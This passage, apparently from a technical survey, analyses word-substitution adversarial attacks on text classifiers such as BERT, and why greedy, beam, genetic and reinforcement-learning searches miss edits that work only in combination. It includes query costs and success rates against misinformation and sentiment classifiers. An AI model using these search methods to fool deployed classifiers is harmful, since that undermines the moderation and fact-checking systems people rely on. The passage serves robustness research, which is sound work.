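Dhamdhere and colleagues expected deep networks to have many strong interactions. The later measurements suggest that interactions affect reviews of every length, but that a small number of word groups account for most of what the methods can detect. A review of 1,024 words contains more than half a million pairs of words, but the SPEX models for the longest reviews had only 82 terms on average, including those for single words. In a follow-up on reviews of 256 to 512 words, Butler found that about 200 terms predicted the classifier's output as well as a much larger number did.

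These counts are probably too low for long texts. SPEX assumes that only a few terms matter, and the paper acknowledges that the method can fail when that is false. In the longest reviews, it left 29% of the variation unexplained. That remainder could include many weak interactions, several of which an attacker might combine.

The hierarchy Butler found among interactions was pronounced. In 20 reviews, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from a strong group were also among the strongest. This seems to help an attacker who tests one edit at a time, since the parts of a useful combination should then be detectable separately.

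But the measure averages a word's effect over many contexts, while an attack starts from one specific text. In the max-pooling example, removing "superb" lowers the margin by 0 if "delightful" is present and by 3 if it is absent. The average is 1.5, so "superb" counts as important even though removing it from the original review does not change the margin.

### How many words a classification depends on

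In 2020, Yuan and colleagues compared BERT and two of its variants with older convolutional and recurrent networks. They found that the BERT models tended to spread importance over more words, which made their predictions harder to change with a few edits. On news articles, with at most 30% of the words replaced, the greedy attack PWWS succeeded on 33.2% of texts against BERT and 76.1% against a convolutional network.

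Yuan and colleagues illustrate this spread in detail with a single news item about the computer maker HP, masking each word in turn to measure its importance. Most models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", whereas the BERT models relied on a wider range of words. That fits the idea that attacks on BERT need more edits. However, as with the deletion experiments by Pham and colleagues, the effects of the words may simply add up rather than depend on one another.

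The SPEX results are newer and separate additive effects from interactions, but they don't show whether recent models spread importance more widely than BERT did. Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT on film reviews and did not compare it with older classifiers on the same texts.

### Masked words and permitted substitutes

All these interaction measures were designed to explain classifications, and a good explanation may not help an attacker. Tsang and colleagues describe a related problem. In a negative review, the words "bad" and "awful" together count against the film, but their interaction is positive because the second word adds less than the first. For an explanation, Tsang and colleagues prefer to report the pair's total effect. An attacker needs the total effect of two edits to know whether they flip the label, and the joint excess to know whether testing them separately would have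 missed the flip.

More seriously, masking a word removes its meaning, while a permitted substitute is supposed to preserve it. In "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from Kang and colleagues, masking "never" turns the classifier's score from positive to negative. "Never" and "fails" interact strongly, but an attacker cannot exploit this by removing the negation, because that would reverse the meaning for human readers too. Random masking also hides about half of a text's words on average, far more than most attacks are allowed to change.

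Masking can also miss useful combinations. In the intensifier example, suppose a blank in place of "really" leaves the multiplier at 1 and a blank in place of "unusual" contributes 0. Masking "really" then gains 0, masking "unusual" gains 0.5, and masking both gains 0.5. The joint excess is zero, but replacing the same two words with "extremely" and "odd" has a joint excess of 3 and flips the label. An attacker has to test the actual substitutes to find that pair.

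## Why greedy attacks miss these combinations

Greedy attacks often miss that "extremely" and "odd" work together, even though they test real substitutes, because they test each one only in the current text. A substitute looks useless if the other half of the combination isn't there yet.

### Where a combination gets lost

Greedy attacks can miss these combinations because of how they rank words by importance. Most compute the ranking once, on the original text, and never revise it. TextAttack's ranked greedy search does this whether it scores words by deletion, masking, substitutes or gradients. BERT-ATTACK also tries only a fixed share of the words, starting with the highest-ranked. In the max-pooling example, masking "superb" or "delightful" alone leaves the margin unchanged, so both words go to the bottom of the ranking, and an attack with such a cut-off may never reach them.

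Even without a cut-off, the order in which the attack visits words determines the context in which it tests each substitute. In the review that contains "really unusual", if the attack reaches "really" first, "extremely" raises the margin from 2.5 to 3.5, so the attack rejects it. The attack then replaces "unusual" with "odd" and finishes at a margin of 1. If it reaches "unusual" first, "odd" lowers the margin to 1, and "extremely" then lowers it to −1, which flips the label.

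Another weakness is that greedy search always takes the largest immediate gain. Most greedy attacks change each word only once, so they can't later switch to a substitute that would have gained slightly less at first but much more after further edits. Taking the largest gain available anywhere in the text isn't reliably better than following a ranking. Yoo and colleagues found two settings in which the ranked attack PWWS succeeded more often than plain greedy search.

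Finally, some attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, discard every edit that brings no gain, however much it would gain in company.

Not every greedy attack has this rule. In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode for plain and ranked greedy search, the search moves to the best altered text it finds, even if that text is worse than the current one. TAMPERS, an attack from *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), also keeps such edits at first. It finds the best substitute for each word in the original text, ranks the words by the gain from each substitute, and makes the substitutions in that order until the label flips.

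| Attack | How it orders the words | When it picks the substitute | What it does if the best edit brings no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | by deletion, once | on reaching the word | leaves the word alone |
| BERT-ATTACK | by masking, once, top share only | on reaching the word | leaves the word alone |
| PWWS, in the pseudocode | by masking and best substitute, once | on reaching the word | makes the edit anyway |
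| TAMPERS, first stage | by best substitute, once | before the first edit | makes the edit anyway |
| Plain greedy, in the pseudocode | no fixed order | afresh at every step | makes the edit anyway |

### Searching for B and C

The invented review with edits A, B and C shows these weaknesses separately. Its margin is 2.0, and its label flips only when the text contains both B and C.

A greedy search that accepts only improvements makes edit A, finds that neither B nor C improves on it, and reports failure. A better ranking would not help, because the search discards B or C whenever it tries one without the other. All six possible orders therefore end with A alone.

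A plain greedy search that has to continue also starts with A. It then adds B, the less bad of the two remaining edits, and then C, which takes the margin to −0.9. The label flips, but A was unnecessary. If the attack may change only two words, it ends with A and B at a margin of 1.4 and fails, although B and C together would have flipped the label.

Neither search finds B and C as a pair, but a search that makes every edit in a random order has a one-in-three chance of finding them, because it succeeds whenever A comes last. A search that ranks edits by their separate gains always puts A first, so it never finds the pair.

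TAMPERS has a second stage that tries to undo unnecessary edits, but it would not help here. It restores the original words one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and after each restoration it searches for new substitutes for the words that are still changed. It stops when it can no longer flip the label. In this case, it would restore C's word first, fail to flip the label with A and B alone, and return all three edits. It would stop before testing the removal of A, which has the highest rank.

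### When greedy search has a guarantee

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of word changes is NP-hard in general, even for some convex classifiers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But greedy search provably comes close when the score has two properties.

As before, f(S) is the best score for the target label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in S. The function f is monotone if allowing more changes never lowers it:

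f(X) ≤ f(Y) whenever Y contains X

This always holds here, because the attacker can leave any word in the set as it was. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns:

f(X ∪ {a}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {a}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains X but not a

In words, adding the element *a* to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one. This is equivalent to the earlier condition on pairs, which rules out positive joint excess.

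For a function with both properties, suppose that the attacker may change m words and that f measures the improvement over the original text. Greedy search then reaches at least

(1 − 1/e) × f(best set of m words)

or about 63% of the best possible improvement. The argument is short. At any point, adding all m words of the best set would make up the whole shortfall. With diminishing returns, the improvements those words would bring separately add up to at least that shortfall, so at least one of them must make up 1/m of it. Greedy search does at least as well at every step. After m steps, the remaining shortfall is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

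This argument fails when joint excess is positive, because the sum of the separate improvements is then less than the combined improvement. With a limit of two edits, the best set in the invented review is B and C, which gain 2.3 together but nothing separately. Greedy search gains 0.6, or 26% of the best.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the score, not the label. If the best set gained 2.3 and the margin were 2.0, the guaranteed gain would be only about 1.45, too little to flip the label. A flip is guaranteed only if the best possible gain is at least 1.58 times the margin.

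This gap can make an attack fail. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and the limit is two edits. Edit P alone reduces the margin by 1.2, while Q and R reduce it by 1.05 each. Q and R together reduce it by 2.1, which is enough to flip the label. P overlaps with both, so P with either one reduces it by only 1.7, and all three together reduce it by 2.1. Returns diminish throughout, and no pair has a positive joint excess. Greedy search takes P, adds Q or R, and stops at a margin of 0.3, so it fails despite achieving 81% of the best possible reduction.

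### What Lei and colleagues proved

Lei and colleagues argue that submodularity is a natural assumption for text classifiers, and they offer proofs for two simplified networks. The convolutional network uses max pooling, and the theorem assumes that:

- the target label's score is a weighted sum of the pooled filter values, without softmax or dropout, and no weight is negative;
- the windows of words that the filters read do not overlap;
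- no permitted substitute lowers the response of any filter.

Under these conditions, edits can only add evidence for the target label, and max pooling makes the returns from such edits diminish.

Replacing redundant words together gains more than the sum of the gains from replacing each alone. The assumption that no substitute lowers a filter's response rules this out. In the max-pooling example, replacing only "superb" or only "delightful" gains nothing, but replacing both gains 3, which a submodular function does not allow. The example violates the assumption about filter responses because the edits lower them, and it violates the assumption about weights because praise counts against the target label, "negative".

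These conditions are not unusual in an attack. Importance rankings identify words that support the original label, and replacing such words usually removes evidence. The assumption is also hard to satisfy with ordinary synonyms. For the convolutional classifier that Jin and colleagues attacked, every substitute would have to avoid lowering the response of any of the 300 filters. If replacing one synonym with another raises a filter's response, the reverse replacement lowers it.

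The theorem also depends on two unstated conditions. The written proof covers only windows of one word, on the grounds that wider windows are essentially the same. But wider windows differ because two edits can fall inside the same one. A filter that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), as in the earlier threshold example, responds only when the attacker makes both edits. The windows don't overlap and no edit lowers a response, yet the joint excess is 1.

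The other missing condition is that each word has only one substitute. Suppose that three filters start at 0 and the score is the sum of their maxima. The first word has two possible substitutes: one raises filters 1 and 2 to 1, and the other raises only filter 3 to 1. The second word can raise only filter 1 to 1, and the third can raise only filter 2 to 1. If only the first word may change, the best score is 2, and allowing the third to change as well adds nothing. If the first and second words may change, the best score is still 2, but allowing the third raises it to 3, because the attacker can then use the first word for filter 3 and the other two for filters 1 and 2. The third word therefore adds more when more words can already change, which violates diminishing returns. The proof fails here because it uses the largest increase over all choices of substitutes, when it needs the increase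 in the largest score. An ordinary greedy attack would choose the first word's substitute that raises two filters, because it adds the most immediately, and remain at 2.

The recurrent network in the other theorem has a single hidden unit, which it updates after each word:

h_t = φ(w·h_{t−1} + m·v_{t−1} + b)

Here v is the word's embedding, m is a vector of weights, and the final score is y times the last h. The theorem requires w and y to be positive and φ to be non-decreasing and concave, which means that its slope never increases, so each extra push towards the target label has no more effect than the one before. Concavity rules out thresholds. It also rules out ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid, which get steeper before they level off. As before, requiring y to be positive excludes redundant evidence against the target label.

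The paper's experiments used more complex networks. The recurrent classifier was an LSTM with 512 hidden units, and the convolutional one used windows of three words and kept some dropout on during the attack. The theorems identify special cases in which greedy search has a guarantee, but they don't show that real classifiers are submodular.

### Recomputing the ranking

One fix is to rank the words again after every edit. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *PARSE*, provide some evidence that rankings change after an edit. They ranked the words of 500 texts by masking, deleted the least important word from each text, and ranked the rest again. Averaged over three classifiers, 45.5% of the words in short film reviews and 72.4% of those in longer business reviews changed rank.

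These percentages overstate the problem, because a single word falling from first place to tenth changes the rank of ten words. Zhan and colleagues also found that most of the changes were swaps between words of similar importance. Such swaps matter little to an attack that eventually tries every word, though they could matter to one that stops after a few edits.

Recomputing the ranking helps when the first edit of a combination produces some gain on its own. In the version of the max-pooling example where "superb" scores 3 and "delightful" scores 2.5, a fixed ranking puts "delightful" last. After the attack replaces "superb", a new ranking shows that the filter's whole value now comes from "delightful", and replacing that word too flips the label.

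If both words score 3, an attack that accepts only improvements never makes the first replacement, so the new ranking can't help. The new ranking doesn't help with B and C either, because edit A doesn't change their effects.

Lei and colleagues' own attack recomputes its word ranking in every round and changes several words at once. It ranks words by gradient, which measures how sharply the classifier's score responds to a small change in each word's embedding, so it needs access to the classifier's internals. It combines substitutes for the top five words and keeps the best combination. It could therefore find B and C directly if both were among the five and A did not displace them.

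The gradient may not identify words that matter only in combination. In the threshold example, the margin is flat around the original text, so both words have a gradient of zero. Testing every combination could also take a lot of computation. With 15 substitutes per word, five words allow 16⁵ texts, or about a million. The reported running times were shorter than those of one-word-at-a-time greedy search, so the experiments presumably tested far fewer.

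On business reviews, this attack succeeded against the convolutional classifier on 55.9% of texts, compared with 45.0% for the one-word search. The difference is not clear evidence of word interaction, because Lei and colleagues attribute part of it to dropout, which added random noise to the scores and made the gain from a single word hard to detect.

### Trying other combinations with the best edit

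BU-MHS, an attack from 2021, takes a cheaper approach. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, object that a fixed order makes attacks inflexible. After changing the top-ranked word, such an attack moves to {top1, top2} and then {top1, top2, top3}, even when {top1, top3} would have been enough. Their search works as follows:

1. Test every substitute for every word in the original text, and keep the best one for each word.
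2. If none of these edits flips the label, take the one that lowers the correct class's probability most.
3. Combine it with each of the other words' chosen substitutes in turn, so that the search tests {top1, top3} as well as {top1, top2}.
4. If no combination flips the label, carry the best one forward and add another word in the same way, up to a set limit.

For 20 words with ten substitutes each, this takes at most about 390 queries, compared with 2,100 for plain greedy search. It needs fewer because it picks a substitute for each word at the start, then only compares words in the later steps.

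BU-MHS fixes a problem with attacks that edit words in a fixed order. Suppose the margin is 1.7 and the three top-ranked edits reduce it by 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 when made separately. The first and third together reduce it by 1.8, but the second interferes with the first, so those two together reduce it by only 0.9 and all three reduce it by 1.6. An attack that makes every edit in order ends with a margin of 0.1 and fails. BU-MHS succeeds because it tests the first and third edits without the second.

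This is interference rather than a delayed effect, though, because both useful edits look good from the start. TextFooler's acceptance rule, the same one that discards B and C, would also have solved it. After the first edit, the second would raise the margin from 0.7 to 0.8, so the attack would skip it and take the third.

With edits A, B and C, BU-MHS does no better than plain greedy search. It carries the top-ranked edit, A, forward, tests it with B and with C, and keeps A and B. It never tests B with C, which is the pair it needs, so it flips the label only after applying all three edits. However, it doesn't discard an edit for lack of immediate gain, because step 4 carries the best combination forward even if it is worse than the previous one.

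BU-MHS chooses each word's substitute in advance, so it can miss combinations that plain greedy search finds. Suppose that "really" can become either "extremely" or "truly", and that "truly" leaves the margin unchanged. In the original review, "truly" looks better, so BU-MHS drops "extremely" before trying "odd". Its best result is then "truly odd", with a margin of 1. Plain greedy search changes "unusual" to "odd", tests both intensifiers again and finds "extremely odd".

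BU-MHS could also help with delayed effects because it replaces some pairs of neighbouring words as a unit, for example "high school" with "secondary school". Such an edit can change two words at once even if neither change would help alone. This method only works for pairs that the thesaurus lists as a phrase, so it can't find combinations spread across a text.

### What greedy search does find

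Greedy search works well when the effects of edits simply add up. Taking the largest gains first then gives the largest possible total for any number of edits, so if any permitted combination flips the label, plain greedy search finds one with the fewest possible changes. It can therefore handle delayed-effect edits that are merely weak.

A ranked search is almost as reliable when gains are additive. With no limit on the number of edits, it eventually makes every helpful edit, so a poor ranking only adds unnecessary changes. With a limit, a poor ranking can make it fail. Ranking words by the effect of masking them can cause this, because a word that matters may have no useful substitute, and the attack can use up its edits on such words. Ranking by the best substitute's gain, as TAMPERS does, avoids this problem.

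A limit on how much the text's meaning may change can make even plain greedy search fail when the word changes don't interact. Suppose the margin is 2.0. Changing P reduces it by 1.2 but uses up the whole permitted change in meaning, while changing Q or R reduces it by 1.05 and uses half. Greedy search picks P and then can't change anything else, although Q and R together would flip the label.

Otherwise, plain greedy search fails only when edits interact, and many interactions don't make it fail. It finds "extremely odd" because "odd" helps on its own. It also flips the label in the A, B, C example if it is allowed all three edits. An evaluation that counts only flipped labels would record this as a success, even though the attack missed the smaller combination.

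Yoo and colleagues suggest, as a question for future work, that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy methods do well against them. Greedy search would also do well if most gains were additive, or if most useful combinations included an edit that helped on its own. Comparing greedy search with beam search can't settle the matter, because a narrow beam may drop the same neutral and adverse edits as greedy search does.

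## Searches that keep edits with no immediate benefit

Greedy search misses the pair B and C because it keeps only one text from each step to the next, and after the first step that text contains A. Beam search keeps several texts. Genetic and particle-swarm searches make some edits at random, regardless of their immediate effect, and attacks based on reinforcement learning try to learn which edits will help later. Each of these methods can keep an edit that has no effect or hurts the attack at first until the search adds the edit that makes it useful, but each can also discard it before then.

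### Beam search, step by step

Beam search keeps the k best partly edited texts at each step. These texts form the beam, and k is its width. With access to scores, the search works as follows:

1. Put the original text in the beam.
2. Make every permitted edit to every text in the beam.
3. Query the classifier with each new text, and stop if one of them flips the label.
4. Keep the k new texts with the lowest margins and discard the rest.
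5. Go back to step 2, unless the texts have reached the limit on edits.

In the invented review, edits A, B and C alone give margins of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. A beam of width 2 keeps the text with A and the text with B. At the second step, adding B to the text with A gives a margin of 1.4, and adding C to it gives 1.5. Adding C to the text with B gives −0.3, which flips the label with no unnecessary edit.

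The search still found the combination of B and C after discarding the text with C alone, because discarding a text leaves its edits available for later steps. To find a pair, the beam only has to keep a text with one of the two edits at the first step. A set of three edits that works only when complete is harder to find, because the beam must keep a text with one of the edits at the first step and a text with two of them at the second.

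### A decoy edit

With only three edits to choose from, a beam of width 2 ends up trying every pair, so its success isn't surprising. Suppose that the review also allows a fourth edit, D, to another word, and that D lowers the margin by 0.5 in any context:

| Step | Edits made | Margin | What a beam of width 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.4 | keeps it |
| 1 | D | 1.5 | keeps it |
| 1 | B | 2.0 | discards it |
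| 1 | C | 2.1 | discards it |
| 2 | A and D | 0.9 | keeps it |
| 2 | A and B | 1.4 | keeps it |
| 2 | A and C | 1.5 | discards it |
| 2 | B and D | 1.5 | discards it |
| 2 | C and D | 1.6 | discards it |
| 2 | B and C | −0.3 | never tries it |

D pushes B out of the beam. The search then tries five of the six possible pairs and misses B and C, the only pair that works. The attack fails if it may change only two words, but if it may change three, it adds C to the text with A and B and flips the label at −0.9. As with plain greedy search, the result includes A unnecessarily.

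A beam search of width k keeps a neutral edit only while that edit ranks among the k best. Its rank depends on how many other edits lower the margin, not on whether it has a useful partner. In this example, a width of 3 would keep B, but adding a fifth edit with a small gain would remove it from the beam.

In a review with 20 words and ten substitutes for each, there are 200 possible first edits. If 60 of them lower the margin, the beam must have a width of at least 61 to keep B. It probably has to be much wider, because other edits also have almost no effect and the search can't use the margin to tell B from them. At width 61, the first two steps take up to 200 + 61 × 190 = 11,790 queries, compared with 19,000 for trying every pair.

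An attacker could instead reserve some places in the beam for texts that the search would otherwise drop. Suppose a beam of width 2 keeps the best text and one other chosen at random. If A is the best, the second place goes to B or C two times out of three, and the next step then finds the pair. This is much less likely in the longer review, where ten places filled at random from the remaining 199 edits would include B or C only about 10% of the time.

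Reserving one place for the best substitute of each word works better, because decoys at other words can't then push B out. The beam has 20 places after the first step, and the second step takes 20 × 190 = 3,800 queries. This method still misses the pair if another substitute scores slightly better alone at B's word and another does at C's word. The beam attacks described below keep the texts with the largest effect on the classifier's output and don't reserve places in either way.

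### From characters to words

*HotFlip* used beam search mainly to change characters, with full access to the classifier. Instead of querying every possible change, it estimates the effect of each one from the gradient of the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier does on the correct label. For a sequence of three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃, the score is

∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where J is the loss, x₀ the original text, and x₁ and x₂ the texts after one and two changes. One gradient computation gives estimates for all the changes to a text, so a beam of width 10 needs only about 100 computations for ten changes.

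The attack recomputes the gradient after each edit, so its estimate for the second edit can take account of the first, but it can still miss a pair. In the earlier threshold example, the margin is 2 − 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). One edit makes the input to ReLU exactly 0, where the function has a corner and software normally treats the slope as zero. The estimated effect of the second edit is therefore also zero, although that edit would lower the margin by 3.

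On news articles, a beam search of width 10 that could change up to 10% of the characters fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence. Greedy search succeeded less often, particularly at high confidence. There is much less evidence on word changes. Under strict limits on meaning and grammar, *HotFlip* found word changes that fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 texts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly, and each needed one or two edits.

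Later word-level beam attacks mostly visit one word at a time. The basic version replaces the next word in every text in the beam with each of its synonyms and keeps the K best results. For short texts, Zhao and colleagues add the K best new texts to the beam and keep all the old ones, to limit the lasting harm of a bad early choice. For long texts, they try an ordinary beam first and use the larger one only if the ordinary beam fails.

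With 20 words, ten synonyms each and K = 10, an ordinary word-by-word beam takes at most 1,910 queries, while the growing beam can take 19,200 because it keeps all earlier texts and so has ten more to expand at every step. It can still lose a neutral edit, since a new text with B is kept only if it is among the K best new ones.

*BeamAttack* limits the growth. It pools the old texts with the new ones and then cuts the pool back to K. Suppose that it visits the words of the invented review in the order A, B, C, with K = 2:

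1. At A's word, the pool holds the original text, at 2.0, and the text with A, at 1.4. Both stay.
2. At B's word, the search adds the text with B, at 2.0, and the text with A and B, at 1.4. The two texts at 1.4 stay, and the original text and the text with B alone drop out.
3. At C's word, the search tries A with C, at 1.5, and all three edits together, at −0.9.

This search flips the label only by making all three edits, so the attack fails if it is limited to two edits. The ordinary beam search of the same width found B and C because it compared B with other single edits. This search instead compares B alone with texts that already benefit from A. It needs K = 4 to be sure of keeping B alone until it reaches the word that C changes.

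Pooling also ranks each new text against the text it came from. An adverse edit always ranks below that earlier text, so at K = 1 the search discards it. The search then behaves like TextFooler, which leaves a word unchanged if no substitute helps. With a larger K, the search keeps the edit only if both texts rank in the top K.

Against BERT on short film reviews, widening the beam from 1 to 10 raised the success rate of *BeamAttack* from 89.0% to 92.6%, but also raised the average number of queries from 101 to 516. Using better substitutes raised success more and took fewer queries. Replacing synonyms from word embeddings with suggestions from a masked language model raised success from 89.0% to 93.6% without adding queries, and using both sources raised it to 95.3% with an average of 140 queries. The beam alone therefore can't explain the attack's lead over earlier methods in the main comparison,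 where it succeeded on 97.9% of these reviews and TextFooler on 90.5%.

### Skipping a word

Fazla and colleagues' version also lets the search leave each word unchanged or delete it. The option to leave a word unchanged lets the search avoid edits that bring no benefit, rather than keep them.

After the search has visited B's word, it may hold one text with A and B and another with only A, because it skipped B. Both have a margin of 1.4. If the search now tries C, only the first text can flip, because only that text contains B. The search must therefore keep the first text to preserve the neutral edit. Fazla and colleagues introduced the option to skip a word so that the search could preserve the original when no replacement changes the probability.

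Skipping is still useful for finding minimal flipping sets, because it lets the search leave out A. To reach B and C alone, a word-by-word search has to skip A's word, make edit B, and keep the resulting text at 2.0 while other texts are at 1.4. It can keep that text only if the beam is wide enough.

### What wide beams achieved in 2025

Fazla and colleagues tested their attack on five misinformation tasks and three classifiers: a recurrent network, BERT, and a version of RoBERTa (a BERT variant) trained to resist attacks. They used beams of width 10 to 60, took substitutes from a masked language model, and continued the search until it had found several texts that fooled the classifier. The attack then returned the text closest in meaning to the original, as scored by an automatic measure.

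The beam attack succeeded on 97% of texts overall. Its success rate was lowest on long rumour threads, at 80% against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa. The greedy attack BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 44% and 41% of the same threads. Against RoBERTa on propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK failed on about two thirds of texts, while the beam attack failed on only 3%.

These successes took far more queries. The beam attack used about twice as many as BERT-ATTACK in the cheapest comparison and nearly 90 times as many in the dearest, where it averaged 10,287 queries for a propaganda sentence and BERT-ATTACK averaged 118. A small test on 30 propaganda texts shows what the extra width bought:

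| Beam width | Success | Queries per text | Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 531 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 100% | 1,334 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 100% | 3,657 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 100% | 7,152 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 100% | 16,500 | 0.63 |

Widening the beam beyond 20 could only make the successful texts slightly closer to the originals. The rise from 93% to 100% amounts to only two texts, and the wider beam may not have caused it, because the number of substitutes tried at each word also increased with the width.

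The main comparison has the same problem. BERT-ATTACK drew its substitutes from a different language model and, unlike the beam attack, could not delete words, so the two attacks searched different sets of texts. The results therefore don't show how many of the extra successes depended on keeping an edit that looked useless.

Many of the successful attacks changed only one word, so they involved no combination. The paper describes these as the majority, but its counts imply about 2,350 of 6,503 successful texts, or 36%. Some of the others may contain delayed-effect edits, but the paper does not report any test of smaller sets of edits.

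The human ratings are a further reason for caution, since raters judged that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning. The raters saw only fact-checking texts, almost all from attacks on RoBERTa, where the measured success rate was 100% and the automatic similarity score was a fairly high 0.84. One edit replaced "together" with "pants", producing "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". A wide beam gives the attack more chances to pick a substitute that changes the meaning, and the altered text may then be a different statement that deserves a different label.

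Besides the usual masking, Fazla and colleagues tried ranking words with LIME, which could help this attack with redundant words in particular. LIME alters many words at random, records the classifier's responses and fits a simple additive model to them. In the max-pooling example, an ordinary ranking puts "superb" and "delightful" last. LIME should rank both higher, because it also samples texts in which one of them is missing and the other therefore matters.

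LIME helped in only a few settings. On fact-checking texts, it let the attack on BERT find texts somewhat closer to the originals, but raised the number of queries from 733 to 5,520. On the rumour threads, it lowered the success rate from 90% to 70% and nearly tripled the number of queries. The sample of 500 altered versions may have been too small for texts that long.

### Cutting an exact search short

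The word-by-word beam also has a neat derivation from exhaustive search. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, begin with a procedure that cannot fail. Let A₀ contain only the original text. At step t, take the next word position p and combine every text collected so far with every option for that word, including the original word:

A_t = A_{t−1} × S(p)

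After the last position, the set contains every permitted text, so the best one must be in it. With 20 words and 11 options for each, the set grows from 11 texts to 121, then 1,331, and finally to about 6.7 × 10^20. To keep the search manageable, they cut the set back to its K most promising texts before each step:

A_t = TopK(A_{t−1}) × S(p)

They acknowledge that this cut removes the guarantee, and they call the method pseudo-dynamic programming. In true dynamic programming, a search discards a partial solution only when it can prove that another will do at least as well in the end. That proof would hold here if gains always added up and there were no limit on edits, because whichever text was ahead would stay ahead after any further edits. K = 1 would then be enough. With positive joint excess, the proof fails. For example, the text with A is ahead of the text with B, at 1.4 against 2.0,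 but adding C takes the first to 1.5 and the second to −0.3.

Yang and colleagues choose the order of the words during the search. Before each step, they draw some of the texts they have kept, favouring the better ones, and try every substitute at every remaining position. They edit the position with the best result next. This look-ahead finds C immediately if the draw includes a text with B, but it can't recover texts with B once the search has discarded them all. They designed the method to find successful texts with few edits, and it succeeded more often than TextFooler and a particle-swarm attack when all three had the same substitutes.

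### Joining edits by chance

Genetic search does not use a strict cut-off. It keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly builds new ones from them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues favours texts for which the target label has a high probability. It changes them by mutation, which alters a word at random, and by crossover, which combines two parent texts into a child.

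Crossover can combine two edits that are useless on their own. Suppose that one parent contains B and the other C, and that the child takes each word from either parent with equal probability. The child then has a one-in-four chance of receiving both edits. If it does, its margin is −0.3 and the label flips, although neither parent was closer to misclassification than the original text.

The search can combine edits from two texts only if it selects both as parents. Random selection weighted by score makes this possible, because low-scoring texts still have some chance of being chosen. Suppose a population has equal numbers of texts containing A, B and C, with wrong-label probabilities of 0.198, 0.119 and 0.109 respectively. If the search picks parents in proportion to these values, it pairs B with C about 14% of the time, and 3.6% of children contain both edits. Among 60 children, the chance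 that at least one contains both is about 89%.

That example is easy because it starts with only three edits. If each of 60 starting texts contained one edit drawn at random from 200, B and C would both be present only about 7% of the time. Otherwise, the search would depend on later mutations to supply any missing edit. With random variation, an edit no longer has to help immediately, but the search still has no guidance on which neutral edits to try.

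Particle-swarm search, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, works differently. Each member of the swarm, or particle, is a complete text. All 60 particles start as copies of the original with one random word replaced. Each one then goes through up to 20 rounds of the following:

1. The particle may move towards the best text it has found itself, by copying some of that text's words.
2. It may then move towards the best text that any particle has found.
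3. It may undergo a mutation, which replaces a random word.

In the early rounds, a particle has an 80% chance of moving towards its own best text and a 20% chance of moving towards the best text found by any particle. By the last round, these chances have reversed. This is meant to make the search explore widely at first and gather around the overall best text later. The chance of mutation is 1 − 2 × (the share of words changed so far), with a minimum of zero. A 20-word text with two changed words therefore has an 80% chance of mutating, and a text with half its words changed never mutates.

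Particle-swarm search doesn't remove particles for scoring poorly, so a text with B can remain in the swarm and acquire C by mutation. It can also lose B. In the invented review, the best early text contains A but keeps the original word in B's place, so a particle that copies from it may pick up A or may replace B with the original word. Genetic search can combine B and C by crossover without copying from the best text, so it suits this pair better, but that doesn't make it better overall. In experiments by Zang and colleagues, particle-swarm search succeeded more often than genetic search when both used the same WordNet synonyms, and against BERT both beat a greedy attack.

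Population searches tend to need many queries. When *BeamAttack* compared attacks on short film reviews, the particle-swarm attack averaged 5,125 queries, against 650 for the beam attack and 114 for TextFooler, although these attacks also used different substitutes. Random edits can also accumulate over several rounds of mutation, so a text that flips the label may contain neutral edits that weren't needed to flip it.

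### Credit for what comes later

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct way to value a neutral edit. A program, called the agent, makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to make the choices that lead to the highest total. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, use the standard definition of the total that follows a choice, known as the return:

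G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward and r₂, r₃ and so on are the later ones. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that flipping the label earns 1 and that any other edit earns the amount by which it lowers the probability of the original class. A neutral first edit followed by a flip then has a return of 0 + γ × 1 = γ. In the invented review, the returns are:

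| Order of edits | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| C, B | −0.010 | 0.490 | 0.890 |
| A, B, C | 0.079 | 0.329 | 0.889 |

At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so A ranks first, as it does in greedy search. At 0.5, the agent should prefer to start with B or even with C, which makes matters worse at first. At 0.9, it should still prefer B or C, but only very slightly, because delaying the flip by one step barely reduces the discounted reward.

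The formula gives B its proper value only after the agent has seen what follows B. The score-based attack in *Learning to Attack* shows the difficulty, because it learns separately for each text and begins by giving every word, and every substitute for a word, an equal chance of being chosen. It then draws a set of words and substitutes, makes the edits one by one, and raises the chances of those with high returns. It stops if the label flips.

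The first evidence that B and C work together is the label flip, when the attack on this text has already succeeded. Until then, the attack can only draw both by chance. With 20 words, ten substitutes for each and five edits per draw, about one draw in 1,900 includes both B and C. At five queries per draw, finding the pair takes about 9,500 queries on average, the same as trying all 19,000 pairs in random order. Meanwhile, the attack increases the probability of drawing A, which makes B and C less likely.

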